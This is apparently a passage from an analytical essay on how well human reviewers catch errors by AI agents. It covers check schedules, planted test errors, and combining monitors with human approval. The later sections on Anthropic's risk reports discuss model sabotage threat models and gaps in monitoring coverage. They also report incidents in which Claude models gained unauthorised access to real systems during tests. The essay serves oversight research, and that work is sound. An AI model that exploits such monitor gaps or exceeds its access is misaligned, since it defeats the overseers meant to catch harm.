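The difference in *s* was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer missed cancers with AI support to 18% more. That range was enough to meet the trial's main goal of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse.

The trial shows that detection can improve while radiologists read less, but not that reading less caused the improvement. Lund University notes that the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, which may have helped the radiologists. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, whereas RADAR lets some changes through without human review.

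Gommers and colleagues could calculate *s* only because they later learned about many of the cancers that screening had missed. They counted those diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The published rates imply that screening caught about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. From those two numbers alone, the researchers could not have calculated what share of cancers screening missed in either group.

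Even this follow-up leaves some uncertainty, because AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared more than two years later, or never caused harm.

The outcomes of agents' actions are harder to learn. A missed cancer often causes symptoms, but a leaked password may go unnoticed. Meta could make the comparison fair by randomly sending half of RADAR's eligible changes to human reviewers, but it would still learn only about errors that someone later noticed.

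Such a trial would also have to be large. If one eligible change in 5,000 caused an incident, 50,000 changes per group would produce only about ten incidents in each, enough to detect only a very large difference. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could run a much bigger trial within a few months, but most companies could not.

### Calculating when to check

An agent can also ask about several steps at once. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates the points in a task at which asking would take the least of the user's time.

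If an error spoils every later step until someone corrects it, a user who finds a problem during a check has to go through the steps since the last check to find the first wrong one. The user then tells the agent how to fix it, and the agent redoes the work from there. More frequent checks take more time, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo when there is an error.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is:

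*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *A* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and the symbols mean:

- *C* is the time the check takes.
- *A* is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right.
- *F*(*m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one.
- *D*(*m*), *K*(*m*) and *R*(*m*) are the times needed to find that error, explain the correction, and redo steps *m* to *j*.
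- *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step *j*. It is zero after the last step.

Every check takes effort from the user. If the work is right, they continue from step *j*. If it is wrong, they spend more effort repairing it and continue from the last good step. An algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best next check from each point.

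Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Each check, each step the user inspects and each step the agent redoes takes one unit of time. The example leaves out the time needed to explain corrections, which is the same on average for every schedule and so doesn't affect the choice of schedule.

If the user first checks after step 2, there are three possibilities:

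- Both steps are right (49%). The rest of the task takes 3.22 units on average.
- Step 1 is wrong (30%). The user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the user is back at the start.
- Step 1 is right but step 2 is wrong (21%). The user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the rest takes 5.48 units on average.

Writing *T* for the total expected time gives:

*T* = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (1 + 2 + *T*) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 5.48)

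The solution is *T* = 7.51. This is the best first check, and if it finds no error, the best time for the next check is after step 5. Checking after every step would take 8.96 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.68.

### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested their method with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person tried both the calculated checks and a single check at the end on every kind of task.

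The calculated checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check took 38% less time, since people had fewer steps to consider. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

Participants in this study answered more requests than they would have with a single check at the end. The results therefore support adding a few checks to a task that would otherwise run unsupervised. They don't directly show what happens when a team replaces approval of every step with a few checks, although that also comes out better in the calculation.

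Participants also had unusually good reasons to pay attention, because six of their seven tasks contained an error. Under the calculation, the recommended number of checks is much lower when an agent is reliable. For a 16-step task, the recommendation is to check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only once, at the end, if it gets 99% right. Even at 99%, about 15% of tasks would contain an error by then, and that check would be the only chance to catch it.

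### When a check can miss the error

The calculation assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is right. But in Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 tasks. In the computer-use study described earlier, people caught only 54% of wrong answers.

Suppose instead that a check reveals a problem with probability *s*, and that users never go back to steps they have approved. If the agent gets a step right with probability *a*, the chance that the step is right in the finished task is:

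*a* / (1 − *s*(1 − *a*))

Multiplying this over the five steps in the example gives the chance that the finished task contains no errors. If *s* is 0.9, 12% of finished tasks still contain an error, and if *s* is 0.5, 46% do. These shares are the same whether the user checks after every step or only at the end, as long as *s* stays the same, because a single check at the end covers all five steps.

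The schedule still affects how long the task takes. The table assumes that a missed error doesn't change how often the agent's later steps go wrong.

| When the user checks | Expected time if *s* = 1 | Expected time if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Careless users finish sooner because nobody repairs the errors they miss. When users miss half of the problems, checking once at the end becomes fastest, because earlier checks prevent less rework. A program that minimised time would therefore ask inattentive users for approval less often, even though nearly half of their finished tasks contained an error.

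The number of checks affects safety mainly by changing *s*, the share of problems users catch. Shorter stretches of work may be easier to judge, which would favour frequent checks, but frequent requests may cause approval fatigue. If users caught 90% of problems when they checked twice and only 70% when they checked after every step, the share of finished tasks with an error would rise from 12% to 31%.

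Time is also the wrong measure for steps that the agent can't redo. In the model, the only harm from a wrong payment is the time needed to repeat the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. Those checks won't prevent much harm unless the people making them can still recognise a bad action.

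## Measuring and maintaining a reviewer's ability to catch errors

An organisation that relies on human approval needs a way to tell whether its reviewers still catch errors. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

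These indicators are cheap, since most approval systems already log the data. But the override rate can't distinguish a good reviewer from a bad one. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are bad and two reviewers each judge 10,000 of them:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| Bad actions rejected | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
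| Good actions rejected | 99 of 9,900 | 178 of 9,900 |
| Approval rate | 98.1% | 98.1% |

A senior engineer could tell the two reviewers apart by rereading the 190 or so actions that each rejected. Nearly half of A's rejections were bad actions, compared with about 5% of B's. But this doesn't give *s*, because nobody knows how many bad actions the reviewers approved. Someone who correctly rejected 90 bad actions has an *s* of 0.9 if there were 100 bad actions in total and 0.45 if there were 200.

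Looking for outliers only finds reviewers who differ from their colleagues. If almost everyone approves without reading, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment apparently did, this method may flag the one person who reads.

Response times are a little more informative. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the coding-agent experiment mentioned earlier, 36 people were each given six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

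Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the action. A reviewer who spends five seconds on both a folder listing and a database change is probably not reading the second one properly. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals attract attention can wait before clicking.

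Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't help much in identifying missed errors. When participants in the programming study missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect.

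### Planting known errors

The direct way to estimate *s* is to put known bad items into the queue and see how many the reviewer rejects. Airports already do this with software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

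A planted error should be the only error in the item, so it makes sense to plant it in work that someone has already verified. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes this for AI-written research, with planted errors such as a flipped sign or an unsuitable statistical test. In one of the programming tasks, the agent had to write a function that subtracts refunds from a customer's bill, and the planted version ignored them. The supplied tests still passed, but anyone who tried a charge with an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

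The reviewer also needs a fair chance to find the error. If the permission prompt hides it, a miss is evidence of a problem with the prompt rather than with the reviewer's ability to catch errors.

Unlike a picture of a bomb, a dangerous command used as a test could do real harm, because approved commands normally run. The safest test therefore changes only what the reviewer sees. The software shows a dangerous command, records the reviewer's answer, discards the command either way, and then shows the agent's real request. Planted bugs in code need more care because other people may build on a merged change, so the system has to block the merge and reveal the test immediately. Someone on the security team should also know which items are tests, or a reviewer who correctly reports one could set off a real emergency response.

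Planted errors can also show where a review goes wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied tests | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
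| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

If participants had only needed to reject the code, *s* would have been about 45% (32 of 71). Most of the misses came from people who made checks that could not have exposed the defect.

### How many tests a team needs

If a reviewer faces *n* planted errors, the 95% margin on the measured *s* is roughly:

± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

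At *s* = 0.8, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way with 25 tests, 8 with 100, and 4 with 400.

A small number of tests is a poor basis for judging an individual reviewer. If 100 equally good reviewers, with an *s* of 0.8, each faced 20 tests, about three would score 60% or lower and about seven would score 95% or higher by luck alone.

Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day and one in 100 is a test. Collecting 100 results would take 50 working days, by which time the developer's *s* may have changed. A team of 20 such developers would collect 100 results in two and a half days, but those results would measure *s* only for the team as a whole. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in *s* from 0.8 to 0.6, the team would need about 80 tests before the fall and 80 after it.

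A separate exam with frequent errors is a faster way to measure a reviewer's ability. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a letter T that appeared in either half or a tenth of the displays. Students who did well when the T was common also tended to do well when it was rare, with a correlation of 0.67. But their average score, the share of targets found minus the false alarm rate, was 56% when the T was common and 40% when it was rare. An exam can therefore help a team choose its reviewers, but it will probably overstate how many errors they catch at work.

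Planting errors in the real queue also makes errors more common. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are bad and the team plants one error for every 100 real prompts, the reviewer sees about 11 times as many errors as before. The *s* measured with planted errors in the queue may be too high for the same queue without them.

A reviewer who rejects everything would pass every planted test, so the team also has to check how many good actions each reviewer blocks. If it does, it can reward careful work more cheaply by paying bonuses for caught tests instead of correct results. In the earlier example, where 1% of actions were wrong and a one-minute check caught 80% of them, the bonus for a correct result had to be at least 125 minutes' pay, and the firm owed it for almost every action. With one test among every 100 actions, the bonus for catching a test would have to be just as large, but the firm would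 owe it at most once per 100 actions.

### Tests that reviewers recognise, and errors nobody planted

Screeners interviewed by Riz à Porta and colleagues said they often saw planted images that made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. In the main study, 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and found a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario in 34% of them. The share was much higher for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags and suitcases (8%).

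If reviewers recognise a third of the tests and reject all of those, a true *s* of 0.5 would be measured as 0.67. The distortion at airports may be smaller, because the screeners who rated the images had first been given an hour of instruction on what flaws to look for. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) later found flaws in only one image in six, and they had a small effect on detection.

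Reviewers are likely to recognise a test if it is out of place, such as a command to delete a database in the middle of a task about fonts. Tests based on mistakes the agent has actually made would be harder to recognise, provided the team keeps replacing them, since reviewers will tell each other about the old ones.

But tests based on past mistakes can't measure how well people catch new kinds of mistake. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* makes this point about planted errors in general. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so a team could judge the same reviewers good or poor depending on which kind of error it planted. Having people outside the team invent some of the tests would partly solve this problem, but a high score would still be good evidence only that reviewers can catch errors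 similar to the ones in the tests.

### Whether planted errors improve detection

Tests might also help reviewers catch more real errors, partly by making errors less rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to Peltier and Becker, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked.

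*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes that experiment. People searched 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told people whether they had judged these images correctly. People's miss rate was then no higher for the rare targets than for the frequent ones. But they raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity, *d*′, stayed about the same. Two later studies, one with trained baggage screeners and one with specialists who look for cervical cancer, found better sensitivity after bursts.

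*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports a second, more limited success from the 2007 experiments. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle that appeared frequently did not help them find a rare gun.

A team would probably scatter its tests through the queue instead of bunching them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this in four experiments with students. In one, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters in 150 displays, 30 of which contained a target. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target, detection of the original targets rose from 69% to 74%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. The improvement didn't depend on feedback, although Becker and colleagues still recommend it.

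Detection improved mostly for whichever letter appeared in 80% of the added displays. In another experiment, all the added displays contained the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen often, which may explain these results. A team that plants only leaked passwords may therefore make its reviewers better at finding leaked passwords but not other errors.

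The gain also took a lot of extra work. Fifty extra displays helped each student find fewer than two more of the 30 real targets. If 1% of an agent's actions were bad and tests had the same effect, a reviewer would have to answer nearly 600 tests for roughly every 1,750 real actions to catch one more bad one. The effect could be larger for rarer errors, but based on these numbers, a team should plant errors mainly to measure how well its reviewers catch them.

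*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether viewing extra images with known targets is a better use of reviewers' time than having a second person check each image. In one arrangement, two people viewed each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each image and used the time saved to view the extra images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants were mostly students. With simulated tumours, the extra images raised detection, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling images with tumours from those without. The paper recommends against a clinical trial.

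Becker and colleagues may have avoided this problem because a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it. Whether an agent has gone beyond what its user wanted is often a matter of judgment, so planted errors could also make reviewers block many good actions. Those false alarms might be acceptable when an agent is about to delete a backup, but not when reviewers are checking 10,000 routine commands, where a false alarm rate of 20% would block about 2,000.

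Any improvement may also fade quickly. Caruso and colleagues report that the effect of bursts carried over into later stretches with rare targets, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says it lasts a few dozen trials. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 result is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

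### Second reviewers

Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading mixed, because one study found that it reduced the prevalence effect and another found that it didn't. In the 2007 experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

The rule for combining two opinions also matters. The two independent reviewers in the earlier example, who each caught 30% of errors, reach 51% together only if either can block an action. If a third person who also catches 30% settles their disagreements, the three of them catch only 22%, which is worse than one reviewer alone:

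0.3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22

The third person would probably do better than that, because they would know from the first objection where to look. If they recognised 90% of the disputed bad actions, the review would catch 47% of bad actions in total. Letting either reviewer block an action catches the most errors, but if the two rarely object to the same good actions, it also nearly doubles the share of good actions blocked.

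Planted errors can show whether a second reviewer is worth the time. If two reviewers each catch 30 of the same 100 planted errors, and their mistakes are independent, they will have about nine catches in common. The second reviewer adds nothing if both catch the same 30.

### Breaks, written reasons and training

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks, and suggest that a missed test could trigger either one. They did not evaluate these proposals. The app-store experiment offers some support for breaks, since people were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day away from the warnings. It offers no evidence for rotation, which also requires each new reviewer to work out what the agent has been doing.

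IMDA suggests that organisations could require a written justification for approving or rejecting a high-risk action, but cites no evidence that this catches more errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite related research in which making people think about a problem before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, though people may like such systems less. Written reasons can also become routine. Doctors at the Saudi hospital described earlier usually gave a reason when they overrode a drug alert, but they still overrode nearly all alerts. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether they would have overridden even more alerts if they hadn't had to give a reason.

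A specific question may work better than a blank box. Mitchell and colleagues propose, for example, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" In the programming study, this question might have led some of the people who ran only general checks to ask whether the code handled refunds, but nobody has tested that.

IMDA also recommends training reviewers to recognise an agent's common failures. For example, X0PA, a recruitment software company, teaches recruiters that its agents may misinterpret unusual career paths. The programming study gives indirect evidence that people can learn to catch more errors. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their first solutions performed. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Practice alone could explain the improvement, as could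 suspicion. One participant said the first results made them think there might be "a trap in the questions".

Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A team may therefore gain more by assigning approvals to people who know the code well than by teaching everyone to use the agent. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to keep doing some of the work without AI so that they keep their skills.

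## Safety arguments that depend on human approval

A company that deploys an agent often has to convince a customer, a regulator or its own board that the agent is safe enough. Its safety argument consists of a claim, evidence, and assumptions that connect the two. For example, the company might claim that its agent will do serious damage at most ten times a year, and offer as evidence a test in which reviewers rejected 90% of harmful actions. One assumption is that reviewers do as well in an ordinary week as they did in the test. If they don't, the claim can be false even though the test result was accurate.

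### Two ways to combine a monitor with a person

Companies often pair the human reviewer with an automatic monitor, usually another model. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *m* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *s*, as before, the share of those actions that a person rejects when shown them.

In a double check, the monitor and the person each examine every action, and either can block it. A harmful action gets through only if both miss it. If they miss actions independently of each other, the share of all actions that are harmful and get through is:

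*q*(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)

With escalation, the person sees only what the monitor flags, and everything else goes ahead. A harmful action is stopped only if the monitor flags it and the person then rejects it, so the share that gets through is:

*q*(1 − *ms*)

Suppose an agent takes 10 million actions, one in 10,000 is harmful (*q* = 0.0001), and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows how many of the 1,000 harmful actions get through.

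| | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Double check | 10 | 70 |
| Escalation | 190 | 730 |
| Monitor blocks whatever it flags, with no human review | 100 | 100 |

Escalation lets through more harm than blocking every action the monitor flags, because the reviewer can approve something the monitor was right to flag. It would therefore be wrong to describe the reviewer as an extra layer of protection. The reviewer's job in this design is to approve good actions that the monitor wrongly flagged. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good actions, blocking them all would stop about 100,000 good actions, and a company might reasonably accept 90 more harmful actions to avoid that.

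The double check is much safer in theory, but people have to examine all 10 million actions. At 9 seconds each, that takes 25,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 13 people. Escalation takes about 250 hours at the same speed.

The designs also differ in how much a better monitor helps. If *s* is 0.3 and the company improves its monitor from 90% to 99%, the double check lets through 7 harmful actions instead of 70. Escalation lets through 703 instead of 730, because reviewers still approve most of the harmful actions the monitor finds.

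### What the formulas assume

Both formulas treat *s* as a constant, but it probably falls as reviewers' workload grows. If the number of actions doubles and hurried reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions instead of 90%, the double check lets through 80 harmful actions instead of 20. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of harmful actions early in a session and 5% late in one. At those rates, the double check would let through 83 to 95 harmful actions, compared with 100 for the monitor alone, so the human reviewer would make little difference.

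An average can hide this problem. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions on nine days out of ten and 30% on the tenth, when they have too many requests to review carefully. Their average is 84%, which would let 16 harmful actions through the double check. But a faulty update could cause both the extra requests and the harmful actions. If half of the harmful actions come on the tenth day, reviewers catch only 60% of them, and 40 get through.

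The double check formula also holds only if the person and the monitor fail independently. If the person overlooks exactly the 100 harmful actions that the monitor missed, all 100 get through, even though each of them catches 90%. With escalation, such overlap helps. If the person recognises exactly the 900 harmful actions that the monitor flags, 100 get through instead of 190. A company therefore needs more than an overall figure for *s*. For a double check, it needs to know how many of the monitor's misses people catch, and for escalation, how many of the monitor's correct flags they uphold.

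A single technical fault can also disable both checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. Human reviewers therefore never received the flagged messages. Anthropic later searched the affected chats with another model, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams. These were chatbot conversations, not agent actions, but escalation for agents could fail in the same way. If a fault disabled both checks for 1% of actions, the number of harmful actions getting through would double from 10 to about 20.

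People also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Someone who relies on the agent's account, as the participant in the failed pizza order did, has little protection if that account is false. A monitor that reads the same account may make the same mistake, so the person and the monitor are less likely to fail independently.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject an action, and the action must stay rejected. Some participants in the programming study recognised a defect but didn't fix it, and doctors in Seoul often reissued orders they had changed after an alert. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of harmful actions but is willing to delay the work to reject only 80% of those, and a fifth of the rejected actions are reworded, resubmitted and approved. The formulas should then use an *s* of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58.

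A company could look for evidence on each assumption:

| Assumption | What would support it |
|---|---|
| *s* holds up under load | Planted test cases on the busiest days and late in long sessions, with separate results for each |
| The person and the monitor fail independently | Planted copies of harmful actions that the monitor missed, and drills that show whether one fault can disable both checks |
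| The person has evidence beyond the agent's account | Tests in which the agent's explanation is false but the changed files or network records expose the harm |
| Rejection is practical | Records of how long work stopped after real rejections, whether the action came back, and whether a manager overruled the reviewer |

Clean audits of finished work could also put an upper bound on the harm that gets through, provided that the auditors can recognise it.

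### What Anthropic claims for human review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the company's models is "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument relies heavily on evidence that the models have no persistent dangerous goals and would struggle to hide such goals if they had them. It also relies on safeguards that Anthropic calls "relatively modest", including human review.

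Anthropic makes its strongest claims about human review of finished code, which takes place before the code joins the company's shared codebases. These codebases include most of the important code for developing models and running infrastructure. The report does not give a detection rate for the reviewers.

Anthropic's safety report relies much less on the approval of individual commands. Claude Code usually shows employees any command that they haven't already allowed, but Anthropic says their review "appears to be weak" against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic says this is probably because almost no reviews turn up anything malicious, so people become less cautious, which is very like approval fatigue. Most users also auto-approve code changes and simple commands.

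A separate system escalates actions for review after they have happened. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model checks at least 10% of Claude Code's edits and commands, with the earlier steps in the same session as context. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. Another model removes common false alarms, and software summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

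In tests, the supervising model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, 98% of another 46, and all of those in two smaller sets. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic did not test the model that removes false alarms, or the system as a whole. Suppose that half of all harmful actions occur in sessions that the supervising model reads, that it flags 91% of those, that the next model keeps 90% of the flags, and that the researcher recognises 70% of what remains. The system would then catch only 29% of harmful actions. Only the 91% comes from Anthropic, so the real total could be much higher or lower.

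Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a later model called Claude Mythos Preview, also raised the question of whether a test covered the whole system or only a part. In April, three days after publishing the report, the company amended it to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system and not the full system.

The February report argues that even a low detection rate may be enough, because staff who catch one attempt at sabotage can search for the others and repair most of the damage. This is a good argument when a model has to make many attempts. If staff have an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they would catch at least one of 50 attempts 99.5% of the time, but at least one of five only 41% of the time.

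Anthropic makes this argument particularly about models that sabotage selected safety research and models that plant hidden weaknesses in code. But it says both threats require only infrequent harmful actions, and a low detection rate gives the least assurance in such cases. Its confidence also rests on its view that both would be hard to carry out without an obvious mistake. The argument also fails for any harm that becomes irreversible before someone finds the first attempt.

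Another part of the case is that people frequently participate in and review every critical part of Anthropic's research. The report rates this as only a weak safeguard against a model that deliberately does poor safety research, and predicts that it will weaken as agents do more of the work. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. That doesn't show that reviewers had become careless. But a human author usually understands the code before anyone reviews it. Without one, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, so more depends on the review.

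An organisation can also keep complete records without anyone reviewing them effectively. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company was running the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for a test, and an error in a third party's test environment gave the models internet access. According to a critical letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The letter says Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents took place in tests, not ordinary work, but they show why anyone who bases a safety argument on logs should state who reads them and how soon.

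Outside reviewers can help find such gaps and are well placed to ask for missing evidence, such as a detection rate for the people who review code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two versions of a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That report is nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February report.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

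- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

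Article 14 most directly addresses the formulas' assumption that rejection is practical, because overseers must be able to override or stop the system. They must also be able to interpret its output, but the article doesn't explicitly require evidence from outside the system. It also doesn't cover how many decisions a person can review in a day, though a regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at 9 seconds a decision.

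The only requirement that resembles independent checking concerns remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to identify someone in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This may remove the second reviewer in some of the cases where a wrong match would do the most harm.

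The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is also weaker than a duty to reduce it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about the risks of agents didn't review more closely, which is a reason to doubt that a training slide about automation bias would raise *s*.

More detailed standards could fill some of these gaps. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards that companies could use to show that a high-risk system complies had been published. It covers quality management, and the others were still in development. A standard on oversight could include measuring *s* under a realistic workload. Without one, a company might decide that a trained employee and a stop button are enough to meet its duty. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside these rules, since writing software is not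 in itself a high-risk use under the Act.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies and argues that people can't do what most of them expect. He argues that the policies then legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by giving a false sense of security. They also let agencies and vendors avoid accountability, because the blame for a bad decision shifts to the frontline employee who was supposed to catch it. In a university news item (Hindi, 2025), Green adds that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

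Suppose a benefits agency is considering an algorithm that would wrongly cut off 100 people a year. The agency would refuse to use it without human review, but adopts it because it expects staff to catch 90 of the errors. If they catch only 30, 70 people lose their benefits because the agency trusted the review. But if the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway, the same review keeps 30 people from losing their benefits. The disagreement between Green and those who defend imperfect oversight therefore depends partly on what would have happened without the promise of review.

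People would often use coding agents even without human approval, as many developers already do with auto-approve. In those cases, even careless approval of some commands adds a little protection. Green's objection is stronger when the promise of a human decision is what makes a system acceptable. A military that says an analyst approves every target, or an agency that says a caseworker makes every final decision, may be relying on that promise to justify using the system at all.

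The case for imperfect approval is strongest for irreversible acts, since later review can't undo them. Suppose each deletion an agent requests has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying a backup worth $1 million. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of such mistakes, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, still prevents an average loss of $13.60 per request, which would easily justify a minute of most people's time. However, taking away the agent's permission to delete the backup would prevent the whole average loss of $100. Weak approval is therefore worth having if the agent needs the permission, but it doesn't justify granting a permission the agent doesn't need.

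Defenders of human approval can also say that it makes someone responsible. When a named person has to approve a payment, an investigator knows whom to ask about it, and that person has a reason to take care. But this can be unfair to a caseworker who has to clear 200 files a day and didn't choose the algorithm or the quota. An organisation could keep the benefit and reduce the unfairness by holding the manager who sets the workload responsible for the reviewers' detection rate, and each reviewer responsible only for decisions they had the time and evidence to make.

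Green's proposal is broadly similar. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts the system. The public could then review the agency's reasons and reject them. Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight, and he acknowledges some evidence that staff do catch algorithmic errors.

This seems right for decisions about people's benefits or liberty, but it has drawbacks. If the agency's current caseworkers wrongly cut off 150 people a year, and an algorithm would wrongly cut off 100 even with nobody reviewing its decisions, then waiting a year for evidence means 50 more people are wrongly cut off. Evidence about an agent may also go out of date quickly, because a new version can make different mistakes, which reviewers may be worse at catching. An agency could reduce the delay by starting with a small number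 of reversible decisions and measuring *s* as it goes. It would then have to be willing to withdraw the system if reviewers missed most of its errors, which is harder once staff depend on it.
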